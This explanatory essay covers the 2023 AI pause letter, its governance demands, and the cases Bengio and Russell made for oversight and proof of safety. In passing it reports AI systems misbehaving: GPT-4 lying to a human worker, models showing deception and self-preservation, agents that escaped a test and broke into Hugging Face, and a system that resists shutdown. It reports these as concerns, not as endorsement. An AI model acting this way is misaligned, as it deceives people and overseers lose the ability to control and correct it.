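# Why prominent signatories endorsed the governance demands of the 2023 AI pause letter

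## What the letter asked for and who wrote it

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter about the risks of artificial intelligence from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm. FLI dated the letter 22 March 2023 and released it about a week later. In it, FLI asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and set out seven demands for the governance of AI. The company OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its newest product, barely a week before the letter's date. GPT-4 is a large language model (LLM), a system that learns from enormous quantities of text to predict the next word, which enables it to answer questions, write programs and hold a conversation.

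The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May 2023 and more than 30,000 within a year. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. So did three researchers who have written and spoken at length about their reasons: Yoshua Bengio, scientific director of the Mila institute in Montreal and a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing; Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the field's standard textbook; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University and a persistent critic of LLMs. Each signatory endorsed the whole text, which combined a claim about a race, a request for a pause and a programme of regulation, but may have cared about one of these more than the others.

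### The argument

FLI started from the premise that systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks to society. The supporting footnote cites works with different concerns. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, criticised the harms of language models that already existed, while Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Russell's own *Human Compatible* are about machines that people can no longer control. FLI then appealed to the Asilomar AI Principles, which came from a conference it had organised in 2017 and call for planning and managing advanced AI "with commensurate care and resources". FLI wrote that nobody was doing this and that the labs were instead in an "out-of-control race" to build and deploy digital minds that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control".

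The rest of the argument depends on the race between AI labs. If each lab fears that its rivals will overtake it, a lab that slows down alone loses ground and changes little, so restraint has to be collective. FLI believed that the labs would have liked to pause and that competition prevented them.

FLI then asked four rhetorical questions. Should people let machines flood their sources of information with propaganda and falsehood? Should they hand every job to machines, including the fulfilling ones? Should anyone build nonhuman minds that could one day outnumber and replace humanity? Should people risk "loss of control of our civilization"? The question about propaganda concerns a present harm, meaning one that existing systems can cause, and the question about jobs also begins with those systems. The other two concern long-term risks from much more capable machines, in particular artificial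 general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across the full range of mental tasks. FLI did not answer the questions individually but wrote that "such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders." A reader could share this democratic complaint and still dismiss the risk of human extinction.

FLI then argued that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, with stronger justification required for systems with greater potential effects. It also cited OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and to limit the growth of the computing power used for new models. FLI agreed and wrote, "That point is now."

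The letter therefore called for a pause that was public and verifiable and included all the key actors. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit, and any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

This last phrase comes from criminal law, where it sets the burden of proof that a prosecutor must meet, and FLI placed that burden on developers. To meet it, a lab would have needed something like what engineers in fields such as nuclear power call a safety case, which is a developer's documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to release. The letter does not use that term. In a footnote, FLI claimed "ample legal precedent" and gave one example, the AI principles of the OECD, a group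 of mostly rich countries, which say that AI systems should not "pose unreasonable safety risk". The example is weaker than the claim because the principles are not legally binding, and because a system may pose no unreasonable risk and still leave reasonable doubt about its safety.

### Training, not release

Training means building a model from data. Release, or deployment, means making the model available for use. FLI described a race to "develop and deploy", but it asked for a pause on training alone. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which appeared on 31 March, makes this explicit: companies could go on offering whatever they had already put on the market, most AI research would continue, and the request touched only "a very small pool of actors". (FLI's call for an outright prohibition, in its 2025 Statement on Superintelligence,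 came later.)

So OpenAI could have fully complied with the pause while still offering GPT-4 to every customer, including any who wanted to produce propaganda with it. The pause covered only systems that did not yet exist, so any remedy for harms from existing systems would have had to come from the governance demands.

The letter does not define "more powerful than GPT-4". In the FAQ, FLI suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy and applying the pause above some threshold.

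The letter said that AI developers must work with policymakers "in parallel" with the pause to speed up the building of governance systems. FLI did not make this work a condition for ending the pause, and conceded in the FAQ that it would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It hoped the pause would help channel political will. Someone could therefore want either a pause or a regulator while having no faith in the other.

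### The seven governance demands

FLI gave each demand a clause and no more, and presented the list as a minimum. In the letter's order, with a gloss on each:

1. New and capable regulatory authorities for AI, meaning public agencies with the staff and the legal powers to supervise this one technology.
2. Oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power, so that governments know who is in a position to train such a system before it exists.
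3. Provenance and watermarking, which are ways of marking machine-made text, images and sound so that people can tell them from the real thing, and of tracing models that leak.
4. A robust system of auditing and certification, in which outside examiners check a developer's claims and put their names to the result.
5. Liability for harm that AI causes, so that an injured person can recover the cost from those responsible for the system.
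6. Public funding for technical safety research, that is, for work on making AI systems reliable, intelligible and faithful to human intentions.
7. Well-resourced institutions to cope with the economic and political disruption that AI will cause, "especially to democracy".

The demands differ greatly in scope. Watermarking is a technical measure, whereas the clause on disruption covers most of social policy and does not specify which institutions FLI had in mind. The demand for tracking is also hard to reconcile with the pause. FLI wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and a government cannot verify that nobody is training a very large model unless it can monitor large clusters of chips. Yet the letter listed tracking among the things to build in parallel with the pause. A moratorium in the spring of 2023 would have begun before any government could police it.

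### Who wrote it

According to FLI's FAQ, FLI staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts "such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell" and with the heads of several AI-focused non-profits. The other signers learned of the letter only when FLI asked them to sign.

Being consulted gave Bengio and Russell some chance to influence the text, but much less than drafting it would have, and FLI's FAQ doesn't detail what either man contributed. According to FLI, Marcus was given a finished letter to sign or decline. He and the other signatories outside the small group of drafters preferred signing to not signing, but their signatures don't show that they would have chosen a six-month pause, GPT-4 as the threshold, or these seven demands.

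FLI acknowledged in the FAQ that "not all our signatories agree with us a hundred percent," and it put a disclaimer at the top that its answers did not necessarily reflect the signers' views. Those answers include the assumption that AGI is possible and will come sooner than many expected, which FLI offered partly in reply to the charge that the letter fed AI hype.

There was also confusion over who had signed. Someone shared the letter on social media before FLI meant to publish it, and pranksters or malicious users added the names of people who had never agreed to sign. FLI tightened its checks and vouched for the names at the top of the list, where Bengio and Russell are listed first and second.

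### "Policymaking in the Pause"

Two weeks after the letter's release, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a fuller programme, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), dated 12 April and revised a week later. FLI offered this brief to governments whether or not the labs heeded the call to pause. Like the letter, it makes seven recommendations, but the match is partly a coincidence. FLI split the letter's clause on provenance and watermarking into one recommendation on leaked models and another on identifying AI-made content, and it dropped the clause on institutions for economic and political disruption. The introduction still warns that AI could destabilise labour markets and political institutions, but none of the recommendations deals with how to cope with that.

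FLI's brief strengthens most of the letter's other demands. The letter includes "tracking" of computing power, but FLI now wanted governments to make access to large amounts of it conditional on a comprehensive risk assessment, with suppliers checking who their customers are and chips that could alert regulators to unauthorised training runs. This would be a permanent requirement before training, and so goes further than a six-month pause. FLI also recommended that developers of general-purpose systems be strictly liable, meaning they pay for harm whether or not they were careless. It proposed that any new national AI laboratory devote at least a quarter of its resources to technical safety, and pointed to an estimate that only about 100 people in the world worked full-time on the problem. Some of the brief's proposals have no counterpart in the letter's list, such as laws requiring operators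 to disclose that a chatbot is a machine, and a duty to design AI systems that put the user's interests ahead of the seller's.

FLI's brief is stricter than the letter in requiring accredited third parties to certify high-risk systems before deployment, so the controls cover release as well as training. But it is more lenient about risk, because a developer could be certified while some risks remained, provided that it had taken appropriate measures, disclosed the "residual risks deemed tolerable" and had procedures for limiting the harm. The introduction repeats the phrase "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", although the certification rule is closer to the ordinary regulatory test of acceptable risk.

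FLI printed remarks by Bengio, Russell and Marcus at the front of the brief. All three urge caution or welcome the letter, but none comments on the recommendations, so the brief is better evidence of what FLI meant by its list than of what the signers wanted from it.

### What came of it

No lab paused. A year after the letter, FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had if anything sped up. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, had told The Guardian (2023) six months after the letter that he had not expected it to stop them, since "no company can pause alone". He told Reed Albergotti in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (2023) that his key goal was to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down. Tegmark was one organiser speaking in hindsight, and other signers may have hoped for more.

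Some of the governance demands have since become law. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand access to such a model for evaluation, fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or have the model withdrawn, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that rules requiring machine-readable marks on AI-generated content took effect on the same day. In July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires large developers there to hire an independent auditor every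 year from 2028. The auditor will check whether the company has complied with its own published safety framework and the act's disclosure rules, which is a much narrower question than whether its models are safe.

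## Yoshua Bengio's case for public oversight and treaties

FLI consulted Bengio before it published the letter, but his reasons for signing differ from FLI's in emphasis and sometimes in substance. He explained them in an April 2023 blog post, *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, which is half essay and half answers to common questions about the letter.

### Why governance had to speed up

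AI had improved much faster than Bengio expected, and he wrote that he "probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago". His title refers to the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A machine passes if it can converse in writing well enough to be mistaken for a person, and Bengio thought the newest LLMs could. He told The New Yorker Radio Hour later in 2023 that most AI researchers had expected that level of competence to take another ten or twenty years.

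Bengio wrote that the challenge of commercial competition had grown "tenfold" since the arrival of ChatGPT, and that firms might rush to build giant systems and abandon the transparency and open science they had practised for a decade. Laws and regulatory frameworks take time to develop. If AI development accelerates and law-making does not, the public will have less protection from each new generation of systems than from the last. Bengio therefore wanted to slow development and speed up law-making.

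This reasoning supports the governance demands better than the pause. If laws take years, a six-month halt closes little of the gap. Bengio signed "to alert the public" and hoped to encourage a wider debate, so he seems to have valued the pause largely for the attention it would attract.

Bengio singled out oversight from FLI's list, along with transparency, and asked for national and international frameworks. His post does not cover watermarking, liability or the tracking of computing power. At a press conference with FLI, he also called for better ways to audit very large models, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. He was more specific about the demand for new regulators in his radio interview. He compared corporations to a special kind of intelligence that pursues profit, and said society has to use law to keep them in line with its own needs.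 For AI, he wanted legislators to leave the details to a professional body of experts, because parliaments could not keep up with the science.

In the blog post, Bengio's first reason for signing was that machines can now pretend to be human, an ability that people could misuse "for political purposes at the expense of democracy". But GPT-4 could already do this, so the pause would not have dealt with this concern.

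### Treaties and public money

Bengio added a demand for international treaties, which the letter does not mention. "We succeeded in regulating nuclear weapons on a global scale after World War II," he wrote, adding that the world could reach a similar agreement for AI. In the radio interview he said rival states might sign one because each has an interest, as the United States and the Soviet Union did, in avoiding a catastrophe in which everyone loses. He conceded that the two cases are "not exactly the same thing" but called arms control a good model.

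The nuclear precedent is less encouraging than Bengio made it sound. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first atomic bombs, which is a long delay given his argument that AI is outrunning the law. Nuclear inspectors also have a scarce material to count. Training a very large model requires a comparably visible quantity of chips, so a treaty might well control training, but using a finished model requires far fewer. Bengio said in the same interview that nobody needs to retrain ChatGPT to make it dangerous: "You just need to give it the right instructions."

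His other addition was to ask governments to pay for AI that serves priorities the private sector neglects, such as health research and the fight against climate change. FLI had asked for public funding of technical safety research and wanted the field to refocus on making "today's powerful, state-of-the-art systems" safer and easier to interpret, so its money would have gone into improving general-purpose systems. Bengio's proposal would have drawn talent towards specialised applications, which he thought were "far less likely to be misused" than generalist systems like GPT-4.

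That is doubtful for medicine, though it may be true of climate models. Three months later, in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that an AI system developed with molecular biology data could help design either a medicine or a chemical weapon.

### Concentrated power

FLI objected to leaving decisions about AI to "unelected tech leaders". Bengio went further, arguing that increasingly powerful tools risk concentrating power in the hands of "a few individuals, a few companies, or a few countries". He argued that democracy, which means power for the people, cannot survive if a handful of actors hold most of it. He also thought a sudden advantage for one side could upset the already fragile balance of global security, and that markets need competition and stop working properly under monopoly.

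If an elected government took control of the leading labs, that would answer FLI's complaint that unelected people are in charge, but Bengio would still think one country had too much power.

Regulation can also concentrate power, which creates a difficulty for Bengio's own programme. If only a few firms can obtain a licence to build advanced AI, the licence protects them from competitors. Bengio raised this problem in the Senate and proposed requiring a substantial fraction of the licensed organisations to spread the benefits, through public funding or an obligation to serve the global public good. He did not say how large the fraction should be or who would choose the organisations.

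### His distance from the letter

In the blog post, Bengio addressed why he had signed alongside people whose politics he opposed. He wrote that signing a letter on one subject did not commit him to the other signers' opinions, and that he disagreed with much of what people had written about existential risk under the name of "long-termism", the view that protecting the far future is among the most important moral tasks. He wanted to weigh every risk by the size of its impact and its estimated probability. He argued that more distant dangers are less certain, so harm to people alive today "should not be put aside".

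A long-termist could accept that rule and still reach the opposite conclusion, by arguing that human extinction would be so large a loss that even a small probability of it outweighs a great deal of present harm. Bengio differs in doubting distant forecasts and insisting on empathy for "flesh and blood beings who are suffering today". His rule also implies that a risk should count for more as it gets closer.

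In April 2023 Bengio was more concerned about people misusing AI than about machines acting on their own. He thought harm was likely to come from people who had bad intentions or did not understand the consequences of their actions, though he also wrote that nobody could guarantee against "dangerous autonomous AI systems" in the foreseeable future. He distanced himself from the letter's mood, writing, "Despite what this letter may suggest, I am fundamentally optimistic" that technology will help humanity through its great challenges.

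### His answers to the critics

Bengio answered the charge that the letter was alarmist by saying that no expert could be "absolutely certain" that nobody would ever put such tools to catastrophic use. The same is true of many technologies, so his argument depends mainly on his claim that misuse was likely. He also noted that the letter does not claim GPT-4 will become autonomous and threaten humanity. That is correct, but FLI did ask in the letter whether anyone should build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", so he was defending a milder letter than the one he had signed. He answered the related complaint that fears about AI are science fiction by citing discrimination, bias and autonomous drones that can kill. These are good reasons to regulate AI, but they are not evidence that machines will escape human control, which was the fear critics were calling fiction.

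Bengio admitted that the hope of the letter persuading the labs was "slim" but said that a public discussion was worth starting anyway. He suspected that many people inside the companies wanted regulation, because without common rules the less cautious firms had an advantage. Later statements support him. Tegmark told The Guardian that many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause but felt trapped. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, publicly called for a slowdown and won support from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk, according to The News International's *AI regulation could be nearing dramatic shift, says ‘Godfather of AI’* (2026). However, these statements only express preferences, and companies can sincerely want a common rule while continuing to race without one.

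Bengio conceded at the press conference that six months was "not going to be enough" and said that more ambitious proposals would have to follow. In the blog post he compared the pause to climate policy, where every step reduces future damage even if none solves the problem. The comparison suits permanent measures better than a temporary one. Carbon that stays in the ground does no harm, but a training run postponed by six months still takes place, so the delay helps only if someone uses it to put safeguards in place.

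### How his view moved

By the end of May 2023, Bengio had signed a second statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and he wanted companies that build systems like ChatGPT to register (Fortune, 2023). In July he told the Senate that he now expected AI to match humans on most cognitive tasks within "a few years to a couple of decades". He had previously estimated a few decades to a century.

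Bengio now counted loss of control among his three main scenarios, along with deliberate misuse and accidental harm, and he thought it could emerge within a few years. As he described it, loss of control does not require malice or consciousness. Developers cannot specify a goal completely, just as the parties to a contract cannot foresee every circumstance, so a system may satisfy the wording of its goal but defeat its purpose. A capable system may also work out that it cannot achieve its goal if someone switches it off, and therefore resist. This is a considerable change from April, but it follows from his rule for weighing risks, because he had less reason to discount the danger once he thought it was closer.

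His programme also became much more detailed and closer to FLI's. He asked for independent audits, registration of systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power, labels on AI-generated content, and heavy spending on safety research, which he had left out in April. He mentioned liability only in passing, as one incentive among others. Instead of a six-month pause, he proposed that governments ban powerful systems that are "not convincingly safe" and enforce the ban with criminal law. His proposed treaty now included a UN agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Domestic regulators would enforce minimum global standards, and trade barriers would pressure countries that held out.

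In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build safer AI. According to Fortune (2025), he cited evidence that the most advanced models were already showing deception, cheating and self-preservation, and his early donors included FLI. LawZero's main project, which he calls Scientist AI, would train a system to estimate how likely statements are to be true instead of training it to imitate or please people. He argues that such a predictor would have no goals of its own and could check the actions of other systems.

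This work changed how he ranked the dangers. In an April 2026 interview, published by 80,000 Hours as *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026), he said that a worldwide dictatorship built with AI was "probably even more likely" than loss of control. A small group could use AI to watch its opponents, shape public opinion and develop weapons, and such a regime would be harder to remove than those of the twentieth century. He ranked this danger higher because he could now see a technical way to avoid unintended loss of control. Developers would still have to adopt it, however. LawZero had then raised about $35 million, while a full-scale model would cost billions, and Bengio said the leading companies were too absorbed in competition to consider a different approach.

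Events that summer made loss of control prominent again in his public statements. OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents, programs that can take actions on their own, had broken into the software platform Hugging Face in July without authorisation. In RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026), he described such autonomous action as the central threat. *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026) reports that he told a UN meeting in September 2026 that some systems were "almost certain" to get through human defences if AI kept advancing and nobody learned how to give it the goals people intend. He plainly gives loss of control more weight than he did in April 2023, when he described it as a longer-term risk that was hard to predict. It is unclear whether he still thinks it less likely than an AI-backed dictatorship, because he named both to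 the Security Council, along with misuse by terrorists, without ranking them.

That speech, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, from September 2026, also shows that he still presses many of the 2023 demands. He wants developers to demonstrate to independent experts that a system is safe before they train it and again before they deploy it, which is a stricter form of auditing. Liability, previously mentioned only in passing, has become a call for compulsory insurance. He also asks for licences like those in medicine and aviation, and for joint work on systems that are safe by design, but he did not mention watermarking or tracking computing power. His tone towards the companies has hardened. In 2023 he thought that many people inside them were waiting for rules that would let them be careful, but in the speech he said that the race was "the product of choices" and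 that the labs could slow down if they wanted to.

The treaty remains his central proposal, but he has changed it to reflect his worry about power. In the April interview he favoured a coalition of countries, initially democratic ones, that would develop advanced AI together, share the benefits and promise never to use it to dominate others. He thought a diverse coalition would survive one bad government better than a single state or company could. He also wanted research into verification, since the United States and China will not trust each other's promises. Public money has since arrived for safety research, as FLI had asked, but not for health or climate. In September, Canada and Germany awarded LawZero 300 million Canadian dollars, which gives Bengio a stake in a demand he makes on others' behalf.

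In October, Bengio and more than 400 other scientists called for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems and to keep a record of failures, which it would eventually publish (BetaKit, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026). This body would do much less than the UN agency he had in mind in 2023, but governments could agree to it without first deciding how much risk to accept.

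## Stuart Russell's case for proof of safety before release

Bengio valued the pause largely for the debate it might start, while Russell treated it as a requirement that developers show a powerful system is safe enough before releasing it. He argued this in The Guardian on 2 April 2023, a few days after FLI released the letter. According to *AI has much to offer humanity. It could also wreak terrible harm* (2023), a notice from his Berkeley research centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, he argued that governments must step in if the big technology firms refuse to see the risks.

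### Nobody knows how it works

Russell argued that nobody, including OpenAI, knows how GPT-4 works or whether it has goals of its own, and that more capable systems may follow. He concluded that the developer must show that a system poses no undue risk.

Russell explained the problem more fully to CNN in May 2023. He compared an LLM to a chain-link fence covering 500 square miles, with about a trillion links that developers tune during training. People then rate its answers, which he likened to telling a dog "Good dog!" or "Bad dog!" Both stages change what the system does, but no one learns from them why it does it.

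Russell worried that language models might acquire goals from the text they are trained on. In a podcast interview for the World Economic Forum, recorded within weeks of the letter and broadcast that August, he pointed out that people write for a purpose, such as winning an election or persuading someone to marry them. A system trained to imitate them may do this best by acquiring similar purposes. His example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which kept urging a New York Times journalist to leave his wife after he had tried to change the subject to baseball and garden rakes. Russell admitted that there could be other explanations. An obvious one is that a system built to continue a text will tend to continue a love scene. But if the burden of proof lies with OpenAI, his case requires only that OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-4 had goals.

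Russell was "not too concerned" about GPT-4 itself going rogue, because long-term planning seemed hard for LLMs. He thought misuse was much more feasible. A propagandist could have the system read what someone has posted online, write an article designed to weaken that person's support for Ukraine, and do the same for a million people "before lunch".

In The Guardian, Russell based his rule on the OECD's AI principles, which the United States and many other governments had already endorsed and which FLI cites as a precedent in its footnote. Their phrase "unreasonable safety risk" is close to Russell's "undue risk". But the OECD principle only describes how a system should behave. It does not require developers to prove anything before release, or give anyone the power to stop a developer who can't. Russell added the requirement for proof and the power to block a release, which are the parts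 of his rule that would have constrained OpenAI.

It is unclear whether any developer could meet this burden. Russell told CNN that "there's no way to show that large language models and their descendants are safe", because nobody knows how they work. Making companies publish their models' inner settings would not help, he said, because the companies don't understand them either. Here he differs somewhat from Bengio, who had asked for transparency. Regulators do approve medicines whose mechanism nobody fully understands, based on trials. That comparison is fair for many ordinary harms, but weaker for a system that may behave differently when it is being tested. Russell noted that GPT-4 had already lied to a human worker, claiming a visual impairment, to get help with a test designed to keep machines out.

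### Release or training

In The Guardian, Russell described the moratorium as a condition on release, under which no such system should reach the public until its developer has made the case for it. The letter called for a pause on training, and Russell described it that way to CNN, adding that he had not been involved in writing the letter (FLI says it consulted him). To the World Economic Forum he spoke of a pause on "development and release". The Guardian description is closest to the policy he defended elsewhere. In the podcast, he said that if a company can't get its system to follow the rules, "then you can't release the system."

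A recent case shows how the two rules differ. OpenAI trained a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and planned to launch it in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company had found high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users asked without checking back. Under Russell's rule, OpenAI could have trained the model and run all those tests, but could not have sold it until it had shown that the risk was acceptable. A pause like the letter's would have prohibited the training run, so there would have been no model to test.

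Customers would have gone without the model either way, but OpenAI chose the standard and judged its own model against it, while Russell wanted governments to enforce one. Asked about OpenAI's decision in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, he said, "I think it's about time."

Russell's rule would restrict researchers less than the letter's pause, but it could restrict businesses much more. The pause could have ended after six months even if no one had solved any safety problem, while the burden of proof has no end date. If Russell is right that nobody can show an LLM to be safe, his rule would keep every stronger LLM off the market until someone found a way to do so or built a different kind of AI.

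A rule on release does not prevent a model from doing harm before it is released. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that one of the two OpenAI models involved in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. The prototype escaped from an internal test. A rule on release would not have applied to it, while a pause on training would have prevented it from existing. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have since taken steps to pause training while they investigate incidents of this kind, although both are also said to be working on more powerful models.

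Russell gave a partial answer to this in 2023, when he told the World Economic Forum that companies should not develop AGI at all unless they already knew how to keep control of it. He compared doing otherwise to generating nuclear power from uncontained explosions. So he applied one test to the release of existing kinds of system and a stricter one to the development of AGI. But it is hard to know when the stricter test applies. Russell thought LLMs were a piece of the AGI puzzle but that nobody knew which piece, so a lab could not be sure in advance that its next training run would stop short of AGI.

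### What he wanted from regulators

Russell gave much the same reason for signing as Bengio: a pause would let regulation catch up. He drew a lesson about timing from genetic engineering. In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California to agree on limits to their own experiments. One of the organisers, the Nobel laureate Paul Berg, later wrote that it is too late to regulate a technology once commercial interests begin to dominate the conversation. Berg's point is a reason to act quickly, but also a reason to doubt that a pause in 2023 would work, since Russell thought the technology industry already rivalled the oil industry in political power and was using that power to prevent regulation.

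Russell did not offer a programme to match FLI's seven demands. "I'm not yet ready to say, okay, these are the five rules," he told his interviewer, though he thought a couple of them were clear.

The first was a ban on machines impersonating human beings, whether particular people or people in general. It would outlaw the fake influencers that companies use to sell products, for example, because they would have to declare themselves as bots. FLI's demand for watermarking had a similar aim, but Russell's rule would give people a right to know whether they are dealing with a machine, instead of just marking content. He wanted the right to be global, because deceivers would otherwise operate from countries without such a law.

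The ban is easier to comply with than his burden of proof because a company doesn't need to understand how its model works to obey it. It would do less about his own example of mass propaganda, because a human propagandist could publish machine-written articles under their own name without any machine posing as a person. Watermarking might be more useful there. Russell seems to have valued the ban partly as a precedent, calling it "the gateway drug" to feeling that governments can regulate this industry.

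His other clear rule was that AI should face the same limits as unlicensed people on giving medical, legal or investment advice. Whoever deploys the system would face the penalty. A doctor could still use AI to help with a diagnosis, and Russell was open to automated triage for people who can't afford or reach a doctor, if a licensed person supervised serious cases. He did not excuse companies that found it hard to stop their systems giving such advice, comparing them to a nuclear operator who says it is difficult to stop the plant exploding.

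Russell wanted these rules to have "teeth", and a voluntary code would not restrain anyone who could profit by breaking it. He also did not want to rely on lawsuits, which qualifies FLI's demand for liability. Governments set speed limits and fine drivers who break them, he said, rather than waiting for a driver to kill someone and leaving the family to sue. Liability still has uses. Russell described how ChatGPT had invented a case of sexual harassment against a real person and cited newspaper articles that did not exist, and a victim like that might well want to sue. But compensation comes after the harm, and courts might no longer exist to award it after the loss of control that Russell feared most.

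New agencies, the first item on FLI's list, would handle enforcement. Russell told CNN that every major country would need one, modelled on the bodies that oversee aviation and nuclear power in the United States, so that legislators would not have to debate technical safety criteria. The agencies would have to coordinate, or developers would move to the most lenient country. He also warned against a "piecemeal, state-by-state approach". American regulation has since developed roughly that way, with Illinois passing its own law on audits.

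By July 2023 Russell was more willing to propose rules. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* summarises testimony in which he proposed several measures, including basic safety requirements, and asked for a framework that could address present harms while adapting to growing risks.

One of Russell's proposals goes well beyond the letter. He asked CNN "what's to stop Dr. Evil" from building a dangerous AGI, even if researchers learn to build a safe one. Laws against malware have not eliminated malware. He therefore wanted computers to run a program only if they could tell that it was safe, instead of running everything they did not recognise as dangerous. This would extend his burden of proof from companies to software. It would also require replacing much of the world's digital infrastructure. Someone would have to decide which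 programs count as safe, and that is the kind of concentrated power that worried Bengio.

### His replies to objections

Russell answered the complaint that regulation kills innovation by arguing that people board aeroplanes because they trust them, and trust them because governments heavily regulate aircraft design and pilot training. Aviation shows that an industry can thrive under strict rules. But Russell conceded in Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026) that safety is fairly easy to define for an aircraft and hard to define for AI, so an AI regulator would begin without the clear definition of safety that aviation rules depend on.

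He also argued that a disaster does more damage to an industry than rules do. After Chernobyl, he said, the number of new nuclear plants commissioned each year fell by a factor of about ten. The accident hurt the industry, but American utilities had placed their last reactor orders of that era in 1978, eight years earlier, and nuclear plants still supply roughly a tenth of the world's electricity. Russell first suggested that the industry had been unregulated, but later in the same interview he acknowledged that nuclear power had been regulated from the beginning and said that its engineers devoted most of their effort to safety. Chernobyl shows that rules fail when people cut corners, which supports his demand for enforcement more than his claim about innovation.

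In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Russell says the head of an AI company told him that a Chernobyl-scale disaster was "the best we can hope for", because nothing else would bring regulation.

Russell quickly dismissed the objection that China will not stop. He called it illogical to do a bad thing because someone else will, and said that China had announced rules requiring truthful output, which many people thought amounted to a ban on LLMs. But under the final rules, issued in July 2023, companies only had to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and Chinese firms opened their chatbots to the public the following month.

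The first point does not fully answer the objection that restraint by one side may give a worse government a decisive advantage. Dario Amodei of Anthropic still holds this view. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes him as saying that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." Russell's better reply, made in passing, is that nobody regains control of such a system after losing it. If so, building one first gives nobody an advantage. This is an argument against racing towards uncontrollable AI, but not towards AI that is powerful and obedient.

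His preference for rules on release also helps here. A country can keep unsafe products out of its own market whatever its rivals do, just as it can ground foreign aircraft, while its laboratories continue their research. It is harder for one country to slow the research itself. Lifland thinks that would take an agreement with China, because making superintelligence safe would take many years and the American lead is much shorter. An agreement looks unlikely, since China has called the latest American proposals for a slowdown a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

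Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had accused Russell and others of being prophets of doom. "We're not predicting doom," Russell replied. "We're saying we need to work on containment." The distinction is sound, since an engineer who says a reactor needs a containment building is not predicting a meltdown. But it depends on containment being possible. Russell also believed that nobody could show LLMs to be safe and that most developers did not think about safety at all, and someone who accepts both claims has good reason to expect the worst unless governments intervene.

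### A prohibition that is "not a ban"

In October 2025 Russell signed another FLI text, the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was both strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably. Fortune (2025) and The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* called this a ban. In a comment that The Daily Beast published, Russell wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures".

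He had also read the 2023 letter's call for a halt as a demand for proof. That reading suits the 2025 statement better in one respect, because its prohibition ends when certain conditions are met rather than after a set number of months. But the statement is stricter in two ways than the rule he set out in The Guardian. It covers development, so a company could not build a superintelligent system even to test it, though this matches what he had said about AGI in his podcast interview. It also requires the agreement of scientists at large, whereas Russell had asked only that the developer make a convincing case.

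A few months after his written comment, Russell told Handelsblatt that AGI should come only when the scientific community is convinced of its safety and the public broadly accepts it. He had not included public acceptance in the comment. It is a separate condition from safety, because people could reject a system that every expert considered safe, perhaps because it would take their jobs. Russell also said that companies should have to prove that AGI benefits people, which is a higher bar than the absence of undue risk.

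### Pacing the frontier

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement that 1,386 employees of leading AI companies have signed, warns that AI may soon automate AI research and that progress could then be too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. The signers include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not ask any company to slow down now, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

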